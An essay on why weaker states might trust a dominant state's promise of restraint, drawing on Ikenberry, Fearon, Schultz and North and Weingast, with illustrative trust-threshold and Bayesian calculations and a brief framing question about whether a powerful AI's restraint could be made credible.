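# Domestic openness and divided government as sources of credible American restraint, and whether an AI could have an equivalent

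## Why would weaker states believe a dominant state's promise of restraint?

In 1945 the United States became a hegemon, a state far stronger than the others in its international order. Its economy and armed forces were still growing, while its allies and defeated enemies were exhausted by the Second World War. It could have used that strength to control Western Europe and Japan, or withdrawn as it had after the First World War, but it promised to do neither. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods institutions for money and lending, the NATO alliance with Western Europe and a security treaty with Japan. Its allies came to rely on its promise for much of their own defence. In *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, the political scientists Daniel Deudney and G. John Ikenberry (1999) argue that the allies trusted the United States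 partly because outsiders could observe its government, power within that government was divided, and foreigners could gain access to it and argue their case. AI raises a similar question. If one system became far stronger than the people around it, could anything inside the system make its restraint believable?

The difficulty with any promise of restraint is what political scientists call the commitment problem. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, James Fearon (1995) showed that under very broad conditions, two rational states in a dispute have some settlement available that both would prefer to a risky and costly fight. They may still fail to reach it, either because each side hides what it knows about its own strength and resolve, or because a state cannot credibly commit to upholding the deal after both have signed, which is the commitment problem.

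A court can make a firm honour a contract it has come to regret, but no court has that power over states. Suppose a strong state offers a weak one protection in return for bases on its soil, and promises not to meddle in its politics. Before the troops arrive, the strong state has good reason to make the promise. After they arrive, the weak state has little left to bargain with, and the strong state can meddle with few consequences. The weak state can foresee this, so it refuses the bases, and both lose a deal they wanted. This can happen even if the strong state's leaders mean the promise when they make it, because they or their successors will face different temptations later.

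A credible commitment is a promise that others expect the promiser to keep because breaking it would be difficult, harmful to the promiser or contrary to the promiser's aims. Sincerity helps only if others can see it and expect it to last.

West Germany's situation was a milder version of the story about the bases. American troops arrived as occupiers and stayed as protectors. In the 1950s, people speculated that a Social Democratic government might one day ask them to leave. An Eisenhower administration official joked that the United States would respond by doubling its forces there, a joke Ikenberry (2001) repeats in a footnote to *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy*. The joke works because everyone knew that the United States would decide whether its troops stayed.

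### What a victor can do with its winnings

A state that wins a great war gains what Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, calls a windfall of power, and it has to decide how to use it. It can dominate the other states by using its strength to get its way in disputes, abandon them to settle their own disputes, or try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that they accept. To build such an order, it has to persuade them that it will not go back to dominating or abandoning them, and they have good reason to doubt it.

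In 1947, Europeans probably feared being abandoned by the United States more than being dominated by it. Sir Oliver Franks recalled that when Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, learned of George Marshall's speech offering American aid, his first reaction was relief that the Americans would not retreat across the ocean a second time, rather than any thought of the money. Ikenberry generalises from this that many governments have worried more about losing American support than about having to obey the United States, because it is so far from the other great powers.

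Weaker states also had reason to fear American domination. George Kennan, who directed policy planning at the State Department, wrote in a 1948 memorandum that the United States had about half the world's wealth but 6.3 percent of its people, and that its task was to find a pattern of relationships that would preserve the gap. That aim was compatible with restraint. Ikenberry reads Kennan as wanting an order designed cleverly enough not to provoke resistance, which makes restraint a means of keeping an advantage.

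The two fears need different remedies. A government that struggles to act quickly is less likely to bully an ally, but it may also be slower to rescue one.

Strategic restraint is Ikenberry's term for a leading state limiting its use of power so that weaker states will cooperate. The usual method is self-binding, which means accepting rules, institutions or procedures that make one's own future misuse of power harder. Self-binding is supposed to lower the returns to power, or how much an actor can gain from being stronger than others at a given moment. Ikenberry takes the idea from constitutional government. A party that loses an election in a stable democracy gives up office peacefully because its losses are limited and probably temporary, since the winners cannot use a brief advantage to stay in power permanently. An international order that rests purely on coercion, or on rival powers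 balancing each other, has no such limits. Ikenberry thinks the order of 1945 had some, at least among the industrial democracies.

### The bargain and its price

Ikenberry, in *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), sets out the deal in most detail. The leader agrees to work within common rules and passes up some immediate gains it could have taken by brute strength. The weaker states agree to follow the same rules instead of resisting the leader or combining against it. In return, they escape the worst arbitrary treatment and get what he calls voice opportunities, regular chances to press their interests on the leader.

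A dominant state has reason to restrain itself even though it would win most quarrels anyway. One reason is that winning quarrels takes time and money, and a state that has persuaded others to follow a set of rules does not have to coerce them each time. *Power and liberal order* (Ikenberry, 2005) gives the occupation of Iraq as an example of the alternative. The United States had failed to bring in its main NATO partners, so it had no treaty obligations to call on and had to hold its coalition together one government at a time. Rules also make the dominant state's position seem more legitimate to weaker states, and states that consider an order legitimate are more likely to join it than to fight it.

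In the theory, though, a leading state restrains itself mainly out of foresight. At its peak, it can expect to weaken relative to others, so it accepts less now in order to keep more decades later. The rules it writes now will go on favouring it, provided that institutions are sticky, meaning that they outlast the distribution of power that produced them.

A weaker state could instead wait, since the leader will be less able to dictate terms later. Ikenberry replies that waiting means living with unrestrained power in the meantime, and that weaker states may need their gains sooner than the leader needs its own. This difference in urgency helps make a trade possible.

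A leading state can trade restraint for cooperation only if four conditions hold. It must be able to do weaker states real harm, since otherwise its restraint is worth nothing to them. (Ikenberry remarks that if Chad offered to bind itself, few states would give much in return.) It must be able to make its restraint believable. It must also want something from the weaker states, and they must be able to bind themselves well enough to deliver it. Ikenberry follows the economist Thomas Schelling in concluding that the ability to bind oneself is a form of power, because a leader can use it to gain cooperation that would otherwise require force or some other inducement.

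These conditions help explain why American restraint was so uneven. In Western Europe the United States wanted a great deal, including economic integration, a barrier against communism and centrist democratic governments, and it could not get these by force. It therefore accepted NATO and a set of shared rules. In East Asia it was even more dominant and wanted less, so it signed separate treaties with individual countries and kept more freedom to act. Ikenberry also cites another explanation from Victor Cha, who argues that Washington preferred separate treaties partly to hold back anticommunist allies that might drag it into a larger war.

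In Democracy Journal's *A World of Our Making*, Ikenberry grants that as the American order spread into Asia, Latin America and the developing world, its liberal logic gave way to more traditional great-power domination. Washington had the same Congress, newspapers and courts when it dealt with Britain as when it dealt with the shah's Iran, yet it treated them differently. So American openness cannot have produced restraint by itself. At most it made restraint believable in the places where Washington had already decided that cooperation was worth some sacrifice.

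A leading state will try to bind other states while staying as free as it can, and Ikenberry describes the actual restraints on American policy as minimal even in Europe. It is fair to ask how such minimal restraints reassured anybody. I think the best reply on his behalf is that the allies only needed the United States to forgo the worst abuses, not to give way in disagreements.

The bargain also depends on what the leader expects of its own future. If its officials believe that their dominance will last indefinitely, or even grow, then rules designed to protect them in weakness lose much of their appeal. In 2005 Ikenberry made a stronger claim, that only a belief that America would remain the sole superpower for ever would give its officials an incentive to cut back their commitments. That claim seems wrong for two reasons. Even a leader that never declines benefits from having to do less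 enforcement, so permanent dominance would weaken the case for restraint without removing it. And officials who care only about the next few years could lose interest in restraint even if they expect American dominance to end eventually.

The timing is also awkward. *Summer Reading*, a Council on Foreign Relations review of *Liberal Leviathan*, takes from the book that a bargain is most likely when the leading state is highly dominant, and notes that the United States is in relative decline. A leading state has the most to offer at its peak, when it can also most easily ignore the prospect of decline.

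### Why a treaty does not settle the matter

Institutions alone do not solve the commitment problem, because a treaty is itself a promise. A state strong enough to write the rules is usually strong enough to abandon them, so weaker states still have reason to doubt its restraint after it signs.

The strong version of Ikenberry's claim in *After Victory* was that the United States had tied itself into so many alliances and institutions that it could not free itself. In the preface to *Liberal Leviathan*, he admits that the George W. Bush administration tried to do so. His weaker version was that a president would not want to try and would suffer for it. He thinks the Bush administration may well have suffered for it, and notes that it retreated from its policies in its last years. A penalty that comes years later gives allies some reassurance, but much less than they would have if the United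 States could not free itself at all.

Ikenberry argues that treaties hold better between democracies. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain was the leading power, and the powers discussed a general security guarantee. The plan failed mainly because the states involved, which were not democracies, could not make binding commitments. Russian policy, for instance, followed Tsar Alexander's highly personal and eccentric views. In 1919 democracies were prominent among the Western victors and a deal was within reach, but states did not reach one until 1945. Ikenberry attributes the 1919 failure to Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness, poor use of American power, missed opportunities and conflicting interests among the allies.

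Three cases are weak evidence, especially since the United States was also far stronger relative to its allies in 1945 than in 1919, which his theory counts as a separate reason for success. The failure of 1919 also fits the argument poorly, because the United States already had a divided and open government then. Still, the comparison with 1815 gives a reason to look within the leading state for what makes its commitments credible.

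The claim is that allies believed the American promise partly because American government was visible, divided and accessible. A free press and competing parties kept producing information about Washington's intentions, so its actions seldom surprised allies. The separation of powers made it hard for any one leader to turn abruptly against them. Allied officials, companies and associations could press their interests from inside the American system. These features made the treaties more credible, and allies could use them regularly through the contact that the treaties required. Ikenberry names democracy and institutions as one of four supports of the American order, along with raw power, the country's remoteness and late rise, and the fit between its society and the modern economy.

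Deudney and Ikenberry use the term "penetrated hegemony" for a dominant state whose policymaking outsiders can see into and take part in. They mean "penetrated" as praise. Some realists, who explain relations between states mainly by power and insecurity, had faulted the United States for lacking a centralised and autonomous machinery for foreign policy. Deudney and Ikenberry answer that this lack gave allies access to American policymaking.

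Their concept covers the structure of the state, with its many points of entry, and the businesses, officials and private groups that work across borders, carrying demands to Washington and bringing views back. They suggest that a Japanese hegemony would have met more resistance and relied more on coercion, because outsiders find the Japanese policy process hard to influence. That comparison can't be tested, but it makes clear that the theory depends on how a government is organized and would apply to a closed hegemon whether its intentions were good or bad.

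### How much trust an ally needs

An ally can reasonably take the risk of trusting the leader if it thinks restraint is likely enough, even if it isn't certain. Simple arithmetic shows how likely restraint has to be.

Say that the ally can join the leader's order or hedge, for instance by building up its own forces and keeping its distance. If it joins and the leader is restrained, the ally gets r. If it joins and the leader exploits it, the ally gets e. If it hedges, it gets h whatever the leader does. Restraint is the best outcome for the ally and exploitation the worst, with hedging in between. Let p be the probability that the ally assigns to restraint. Joining is then worth p × r + (1 − p) × e on average, and the ally does at least as well by joining as by hedging when that sum is no smaller than h. Solving for p gives

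p ≥ (h − e) / (r − e).

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the probability of restraint at which a weaker party does equally well by cooperating or hedging. Above it, cooperating is better. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Situation | r | e | h | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | −20 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Institutions limit the loss | 10 | −5 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Hedging becomes dangerous | 10 | −20 | −10 | 1/3 |
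| Exploitation is ruinous | 10 | −1,000 | 0 | about 99% |

If an ally thinks restraint is as likely as not, p is 1/2. In the starting case, joining is worth −5 to it on average, so it hedges. If institutions cap the loss at −5, joining is worth 2.5, so it joins. It joins because being wrong about the leader would now do it less harm, even though its opinion of the leader hasn't changed.

The leader can therefore earn an ally's trust by giving the ally reason to raise p or by limiting what the ally would lose if that trust were misplaced. Lowering the returns to power can do both, because a leader that stands to gain less from exploiting an ally has less reason to try. Limiting the loss matters most when exploitation would ruin the ally for good, as in the last row, where even 95 percent confidence in the leader is not enough.

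In the third row, a Soviet threat makes standing alone more dangerous. This lowers the threshold exactly as much as the institutions do in the second row, so the ally joins without trusting the United States any more than before. The fact that Western Europe and Japan joined therefore cannot show on its own that American openness persuaded them.

The formula also separates the three parts of the claim. Divided government might raise p by making exploitation harder to start, or limit the loss by making it easier to stop. Access might do the same if allies can use it to prevent a harmful decision or get one reversed. Visibility alone affects only p, which it can lower as well as raise, since an ally that can see into Washington may see something that alarms it.

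## What can allies learn by watching an open government?

If an American president in the 1950s had wanted to use the troops in West Germany to bully its government, he would have needed orders from the Pentagon, advice from the State Department and probably money from Congress, so many people would have heard of the plan before he could carry it out. Some of them would have objected. The rival party might have won votes by making the plan public, and newspapers would have been eager to print it. The West German embassy could then have read about it in time to protest or prepare. Months without such a story would also have reassured the embassy a little.

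Allies of an open government get early warning when its policy is about to change. They can also judge how serious a promise is by seeing who supports it and how well it survives attack. Ikenberry makes both claims, though he states the first more strongly in some works than in others. In 1999 Deudney and Ikenberry wrote that American decision-making was so transparent that secondary powers were "not subject to surprises". Ikenberry (2002), in *America Unrivaled*, claims only that transparency reduces surprises and eases partners' fears of abrupt changes. He adds that competing parties and an independent press "expose the underlying integrity and viability of major policy commitments". He grants that this process can produce mixed and ambiguous policies, and in his 2001 essay that the messiness of democracy can confuse foreign observers. He still thinks democracies produce more consistent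 and credible policies than autocracies do over the long term.

The milder claim about surprises is the better one. In July 1971 Richard Nixon announced on television that he would visit China. Japan had kept its distance from Beijing for two decades at Washington's urging, yet its government had less than an hour's warning. Henry Kissinger had arranged the visit on a secret trip, and very few officials had to know because the visit needed no troops, money or legislation. A plan's visibility depends a good deal on how many people are needed to carry it out.

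The claim about parties and the press also has a problem. Ikenberry supports it with an article about threats of war, and much of the research on what open politics reveals is about threats. The target of a threat doubts that a state will act, whereas an ally relying on restraint doubts that it will hold back. A state's power makes its threats easier to believe but its promises of restraint harder to believe. So even if open politics makes threats more credible, it may do little for promises of restraint.

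### The price of breaking one's word

The article Ikenberry cites, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994), is about audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home or abroad for breaking a public commitment. Fearon models a crisis as a contest of endurance between two leaders, each of whom can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down suffers audience costs, which grow the longer the public confrontation lasts.

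This penalty is separate from the loss of whatever the leaders are quarrelling over. A president who gives up an island after vowing to defend it loses the island and also looks weak or dishonest. Leaders who don't intend to fight therefore have reason not to make such vows, so an opponent can learn something when a leader makes one. The vow may also change the leader's intentions, since a leader who would not have fought for the island may fight to avoid the humiliation. Fearon expected democracies to do better in crises because their leaders answer to a large domestic audience.

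The same reasoning could apply to restraint. A president might publicly promise never to use American bases in a country without its government's consent. The host government has more reason to believe the promise if it can see that American voters would punish a breach.

But voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise of restraint, since doing so harms foreigners and possibly benefits the voters. Backing down from a threat, by contrast, embarrasses the voters' own country.

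The experimental evidence on promises is thin and mixed. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues asked Americans about presidents who backed down from threats and presidents who entered a conflict after promising to stay out. Respondents disapproved more of a president who broke the promise to stay out, according to Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*. An experiment by Quek also found that people punish leaders for breaking a commitment to peace, but in 2023 Takei and Paolino could not reproduce the result of Levy and colleagues. Even the positive findings may not apply to promises about how a president will treat allies, because voters who object to entering a war may be thinking of the harm to themselves, and pressing an ally for a trade concession does them very little harm.

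Historical evidence for audience costs is weak even for threats. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for the mechanism in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any sign of it. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to leave themselves a way out. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched the leader's words, and no dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. When voters did care about national honour, they cared even if the leader had not threatened anyone. The authoritarian governments being threatened did not understand the other country's domestic politics in the way the theory requires. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, similarly argue that audience costs cannot work as a signal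 if people in the other country don't notice them.

Defenders of the theory reasonably reply that leaders who foresee the punishment will avoid the bluffs that would bring it on, so historians should rarely see it happen. Snyder and Borghard agree that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but think they do so mainly because bluffing is bad policy. Punishment would be rare under either explanation, so counting punished leaders will not show which is right.

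Their finding about voters and policy is a bigger problem for the case for restraint. If voters judge a policy by its substance, they will punish a president for exploiting an ally only if they dislike the exploitation itself, and the earlier promise adds little. Leaders who like vague threats also have good reason to like vague promises. The North Atlantic Treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but requires each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary", so a president could send very little help and still claim to have kept the promise.

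### Losing credibility abroad

Foreigners can also punish a state for breaking a promise by refusing to believe its next one. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who ran laboratory experiments on trust between rivals, noted how little empirical work there was on how states reassure one another. Takei's 2025 experiment helps fill that gap.

In May 2024, Takei gave 1,515 American adults a short story set in the 2030s in which either China or Japan announced a massive military buildup. Half of the respondents were also told that the buildup departed from an earlier commitment, either China's to a peaceful rise or Japan's to military restraint. All respondents then rated from 1 to 4 how likely they were to believe that country's future commitments. The buildup was the same in every version, so any difference between the two halves came from the news of the broken commitment.

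For China, that news lowered the average rating by 0.40 points, and the share of people likely to believe future Chinese commitments fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the average fell from 3.07 to 2.91. The equivalent share fell by 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The gap between the two countries was statistically significant, which fits Takei's expectation that people are harder on a rival than on an ally.

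The result was less clear when Takei asked other questions, such as whether respondents trusted the country's government or wanted to work with it. Only three of eight comparisons showed a significant drop, and China did no worse than Japan.

These results give allies some reason to think that breaking a promise will hurt the leader who made it. Takei leaves open whether it hurts enough to make leaders keep their promises. An ally that the leader has exploited may also be less lenient than Americans were towards Japan. Americans might welcome a Japanese buildup because it helps them, but the victim of a broken promise has no such reason to be forgiving.

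The experiment also gives no special support to the case for open government. Respondents penalized China, which has no competing parties or free press, more heavily than Japan. A foreign audience needs to remember the promise and see that it was broken, and it can do both without seeing inside the government when the breach is as large as a military buildup. Domestic audience costs may not be unique to democracies either, since Snyder and Borghard accept that some authoritarian leaders answer to a domestic elite.

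### When the opposition agrees

A government has reason to exaggerate its own sincerity, but its political opponents usually don't, so their public statements can be more informative. *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (Schultz, 1998) models this idea with a government and an opposition party that each publicly declare whether they support using force. A foreign rival hears both and then decides how to respond, and voters later judge both parties by the outcome. In the model, adding the opposition party lowers the probability of war because the rival learns more about what the government is prepared to do.

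Schultz's *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* argues that a political opposition affects a government's threats in two ways. If a war would be unpopular, the opposition has electoral reasons to speak against it, which makes bluffing riskier for the government. Schultz calls this the restraining effect. If the war looks winnable with few losses, the opposition does better to support the government, to avoid having opposed a success. Because nobody forced the opposition to agree, its support makes the threat more believable. Schultz calls this the confirmatory effect.

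Schultz tested these ideas on roughly 1,800 crises between 1816 and 1984. He estimated that, other things being equal, a state is a third to a half less likely to start a crisis by threatening force after it becomes a democracy. When democracies did start one, their targets were about 30 percent less likely to respond with military action. In 56 attempts to protect another state from attack, democracies tended to do better, especially when all the major opposition parties backed the threat.

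Schultz examined four British crises, from the one that led to the Boer War in 1899 to the dispute over Rhodesian independence in 1965. In each, the government expected public dissent from the opposition to make it hard to make a believable threat. There is also evidence that the rival governments were watching British politics and drew the same conclusion.

That is better evidence than any available for audience costs, but it has limits. Snyder and Borghard point out that statistical studies struggle to separate one informational advantage of democracy from another. Democracies might, for example, analyse their options better before making a threat. All of these results are also about whether opponents give way, which is a different question from whether allies feel safe.

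The confirmatory effect seems to carry over to promises. In July 1949 the Senate approved the North Atlantic Treaty by 82 votes to 13, and most Republicans voted for it even though a Democratic president, Harry Truman, had negotiated it. Allies could reasonably conclude from the vote that the commitment would survive a change of party in the White House, which they could not have learned from Truman's statements alone.

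The restraining effect carries over less well to the treatment of allies. An opposition party attacks a war because voters may come to regret it. If pressuring an ally is popular at home, the same party may gain more by keeping quiet, or even by demanding more pressure. The ally would then hear no objection in Washington, but that silence would not be evidence of restraint. American politics gives good warning of policies that American voters will dislike, and these overlap only partly with the policies an ally has reason to fear. Foreigners also learn very little from an opposition that attacks everything the government does, as can happen in a polarised country.

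### Reading motives from a debate

Andrew Kydd's *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) comes closest to addressing what the allies needed to know. A state that wants only security may buy the same weapons as a state that wants to expand, so a neighbour cannot easily tell them apart by looking at their armies. Kydd argued that democracies can more easily prove that they want only security. Their leaders have to win support for foreign policy in public, and anyone who favours expansion has to argue for it where foreigners can listen. Observers can follow the debate and see which aims win, whereas officials in a closed state can hide both the debate and its outcome.

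Unlike the work on audience costs and opposition parties, this argument is directly about whether a state means harm. But it assumes that officials reveal their real aims in public. George Kennan's 1948 memorandum about preserving the gap between American wealth and everyone else's was secret, and the edition Ikenberry cites came out in 1975. For those 27 years, an ally that relied on the public debate would have missed one of the frankest statements of American aims.

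Rosato (2014) takes the doubt much further in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*. He argues that neither a great power's domestic characteristics nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions, and that competition between states will therefore remain the norm. Kydd and other scholars replied to him in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015).

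Imperfect evidence can be enough for an ally deciding whether to join an American alliance, because its trust only has to pass a threshold. That holds even if great powers can't reach confident conclusions about one another, and Rosato may well be right that they can't. A harder problem for Kydd's argument is that motives change. An ally watching the debate of 1949 could learn what American politicians wanted then, but much less about what their successors would want in 1969.

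### What no news is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much an ally can learn from watching. Suppose an ally thinks restraint and exploitation are equally likely and has a trust threshold of 2/3. Suppose also that open politics would expose an exploitative plan 60 percent of the time and raise a false alarm about a restrained leader 10 percent of the time, perhaps because a senator makes a wild speech or a newspaper gets a story wrong. The ally watches for a while and sees nothing alarming.

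It may help to imagine 200 leaders, half of them restrained and half exploitative. Among the 100 restrained leaders, 90 cause no alarm. Among the 100 exploitative ones, 40 escape exposure. That leaves 130 leaders about whom the ally hears nothing bad, and 90 of them are restrained. In symbols,

P(restraint | no alarm) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69.

This is just above 2/3, so the ally joins. If secrecy cuts the chance of exposing a real plan to 10 percent, restrained and exploitative leaders cause alarm equally often. The absence of an alarm then doesn't change the ally's trust, which stays at 0.50. The table adds a case in which false alarms are more common. All the numbers are illustrative.

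| Situation | Real plans exposed | False alarms | Trust after no alarm | Trust after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open politics | 60% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Secrecy | 10% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Noisy politics | 60% | 30% | 0.64 | 0.33 |

The margin in the first row is slim. If open politics exposed fewer than 55 percent of exploitative plans, the ally would fall short of its threshold even after hearing of no such plans.

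Openness also doesn't raise trust on average. In the first row, the ally has a 65 percent chance of ending up with trust at 0.69 and a 35 percent chance of ending up at 0.14, which average out to the 0.50 it started with. But the ally gains some ability to tell restrained leaders from exploitative ones. Without any information it would hedge against all of them, whereas now it joins 90 percent of the restrained leaders and 40 percent of the exploitative ones. A restrained leader therefore gains more from being watched than an exploitative one does.

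How much openness an ally needs also depends on the stakes. In the previous section's example of a ruinous betrayal, the trust threshold was about 99 percent. An ally starting from even odds, with false alarms still at 10 percent, would reach that threshold only if politics exposed about 99 percent of exploitative plans. No press or parliament exposes that many. The same calculation would apply to inspecting an AI model.

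### Too much to listen to

In *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999), Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord argue that openness can make international crises worse, partly by causing false alarms. An open society produces a huge amount of talk about foreign policy, much of it from people with no power to decide anything, and foreign observers have to work out which voices matter. The press may give more space to belligerent statements than to conciliatory ones, and observers who already expect hostility can always find a quotation to confirm it. Publicity can also spoil quiet attempts at compromise.

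The last row of the table shows how this could affect an ally. Open politics still exposes 60 percent of exploitative plans, but it also raises false alarms about 30 percent of restrained leaders. Hearing nothing bad now lifts trust to only 0.64, below the threshold. At that rate of exposure, trust reaches the threshold only if false alarms affect at most 20 percent of restrained leaders.

Ikenberry's answer, that democracies are more consistent over the long term, helps somewhat. Finel and Lord were writing about crises, when a frightened government may have only days to interpret what it hears, whereas an ally has years. Its diplomats can learn which committee chairmen have influence, and they can call an official to ask whether a speech matters. This experience should reduce false alarms, though a new ally or one with a small embassy will have less of it.

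### What an open government hides

Secrecy is worse than noise for allies because it takes the evidence out of public view, and open politics gives leaders an extra reason to be secretive. If voters would object to a policy, a government that wants to pursue it anyway has to hide it from them, which usually means hiding it from foreigners too. *Why do states bother to deceive?* (2008) gives this explanation for why democratic governments mislead their own citizens about what they do abroad. Dictators who can ignore public opinion have less need to mislead theirs.

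Democracies also have the means to hide abuses, since a government that can keep legitimate secrets can usually keep illegitimate ones, at least for a time. Michael Colaresi's *The Potential Abuses of National Security Secrecy* (2014) stresses that leaders can abuse a democracy's capacity for secrecy, and that the public knows it. Its examples include Watergate and Project Azorian, the CIA's secret attempt to raise a sunken Soviet submarine.

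The United States made heavy use of its capacity for covert action during the Cold War. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert American attempts to change or prop up foreign governments between 1947 and 1989, and only 6 overt ones. Officials therefore meant to hide the American role in about nine out of ten cases. Some of these operations were exposed anyway. *The New York Times*, for example, reported on preparations for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba ten days before it began. Still, the count casts doubt on the idea that American openness gave other countries reliable warning of American interference.

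Most of these operations were not aimed at the main allies, but the United States also meddled in the domestic politics of Japan, which hosted American bases. Before Japan's 1958 election, the CIA began secretly giving money to a few pro-American conservative politicians, who were told only that the help came from American businessmen. The State Department did not acknowledge this until 2006, almost half a century later, in its official history of American foreign relations.

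A defender of the visibility argument can reply that these operations were small. A few officers with cash can influence an election, but turning NATO into an instrument of domination would take thousands of people and several years, and some of them would talk. This reply seems right, and it implies that openness protects allies mainly against large, slow abuses, which are also the most likely to ruin them. Openness offers little protection against a secret payment until long afterwards.

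An open government can still hide its spying on allies for years. In October 2013 the German government said it had information that American intelligence might have monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. The White House answered that the United States was not monitoring her communications and would not do so, but it did not deny having done so in the past. For months before this, journalists had been publishing disclosures from documents given to them by Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor. Neither Congress nor the opposition party had warned the Germans. Germany asked the United States for an agreement not to spy on each other and stayed in the alliance even though it didn't get one.

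## Does divided government make a promise harder to break?

Knowing about a breach, as Germany did when it heard about the spying, is of limited use to an ally unless somebody in Washington has both the power and the wish to prevent such breaches. The separation of powers is supposed to provide such people. Ikenberry was partly answering the realist Kenneth Waltz, who thought that a state with no equal is unrestrained and therefore dangerous to others. Divided government suggests the reply that restraint can come from inside the state.

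In political science, a veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Suppose the United States has 300,000 troops in Europe, and any cut needs the agreement of the president, the House and the Senate. The president would like 100,000 troops there, the House 150,000 and the Senate 200,000, and each prefers whichever number is closer to its own. All three prefer 200,000 to 300,000, so they can agree to cut 100,000 troops even though each holds a veto. If the Senate wanted to keep all 300,000, no cut could pass.

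Adding a fourth body that wanted 180,000 would change nothing in either case. George Tsebelis, who developed the general theory of veto players, made this point about bodies whose preferences lie between those of the others. More vetoes help an ally only by making it more likely that someone who holds one wants to keep the promise.

### Lending to a king

The standard historical model comes from North and Weingast (1989), who asked in *Constitutions and Commitment* why people lent so much more to the English government after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. A king who wants a loan has every reason to promise repayment, but once he has the money he has a reason not to repay. If he expects to borrow again, concern for his reputation may make him pay. A king fighting for his throne, however, cares little about loans he might want in ten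 years, so concern for reputation protected lenders least in wartime, when kings needed money.

The early Stuart kings broke their promises to lenders. In 1617 James I raised nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. When the year was up, he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8 percent in 1624 without asking the lenders, and repaid the principal only in 1628. Lenders could not count on the courts, because the king paid the judges and dismissed chief justices who ruled against him.

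After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. Parliament also controlled new taxes and gained the right to audit spending. The Crown and Parliament together set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on particular loans. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will. From 1694 the new Bank of England handled the government's loan accounts, so a government that cheated its existing lenders would have had trouble drawing on its current loan.

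North and Weingast give two reasons why the king didn't ignore these limits. Parliament's side had already dethroned Charles I and James II, which made the threat of removal believable. In return for its new powers, Parliament also gave the Crown enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France, so William III had less need to cheat. Parliament faced limits too, because only the Crown could propose spending and the courts were independent of both.

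The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or roughly 40 percent of national income. The government paid 14 percent interest on its first long-term loan in 1693, 6 to 8 percent by the end of that decade, and 3 percent in the 1730s. Heavy borrowing normally pushes interest rates up, so North and Weingast infer from the fall in rates that lenders had come to see the government as a much safer borrower.

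The timing supports the theory less than those two end points suggest. Sussman and Yafeh found, in a reply also titled *Constitutions and Commitment*, that the risk premium on British debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688, and that it moved with wars and political instability. Other critics argue that the important reforms came gradually before the revolution. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox 2012) still defends 1688 as a turning point but credits a different set of constitutional reforms. Lenders may have needed years to trust the new arrangement, though that would not explain why rates later went back up.

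### Whose veto it is

Most members of Parliament were landowners, and a default would have let them pay less land tax. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, uses party politics to explain why they still protected London's bankers. Financiers held only 10 to 15 percent of the seats in the Commons, but they belonged to the Whig coalition, whose landowning members wanted their support on religion, foreign policy and the succession to the throne. Whig leaders could also discipline their members, partly by influencing who stood for election. The Whig majority of 1708 to 1710 even voted to raise the land tax, which most of its own members had to pay.

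The Tories were much less friendly to lenders. They won a landslide in October 1710, and Bank of England shares fell 20 percent between July, when a Tory ministry was forming, and early November. The government had to pay more for long-term loans. In 1711 it converted short-term navy debts into shares in the new South Sea Company without giving the creditors a free choice. Rates fell sharply after the Whigs took control of both houses in 1715. England was at peace by then, which would have lowered rates anyway, but they fell below the levels of earlier periods of peace. In Stasavage's regression for 1690 to 1730, rates are about two percentage points lower under complete Whig control of Parliament than under complete Tory control. The regression has few observations, though it controls for inflation, the amount borrowed and a general downward trend.

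The formal vetoes were the same under both parties. On this evidence, having several of them was not enough to reassure lenders, and it may not have been necessary either. In *Partisan politics and public debt* (2007), Stasavage argues that British credit became secure only in 1715, when the Whigs, who were allied with the lenders, gained unchecked control of the government. He also argues that the size of the Whig majority tracks the government's credibility better than political stability does.

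When Louis XIV of France died in 1715, he left enormous debts. The duc de Saint-Simon urged the regent to summon the Estates General, a national assembly that had not met for a century, so that it could repudiate them. He reasoned that the king's creditors were Parisian financiers, while most of the deputies would come from the provinces and would prefer state bankruptcy to new taxes. Adding a representative body would have made default easier, because the regent could have shared the blame.

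American allies are in a weaker position than the English lenders in one respect, because they have no seats in Congress. A Senate veto could protect West Germany only if enough senators had their own reasons to want it protected. They evidently did in 1955, when a large bipartisan majority approved West Germany's entry into the North Atlantic Treaty. Their reasons included fear of the Soviet Union, and nothing in the constitution guaranteed that those reasons would last.

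### Do democracies keep their alliances?

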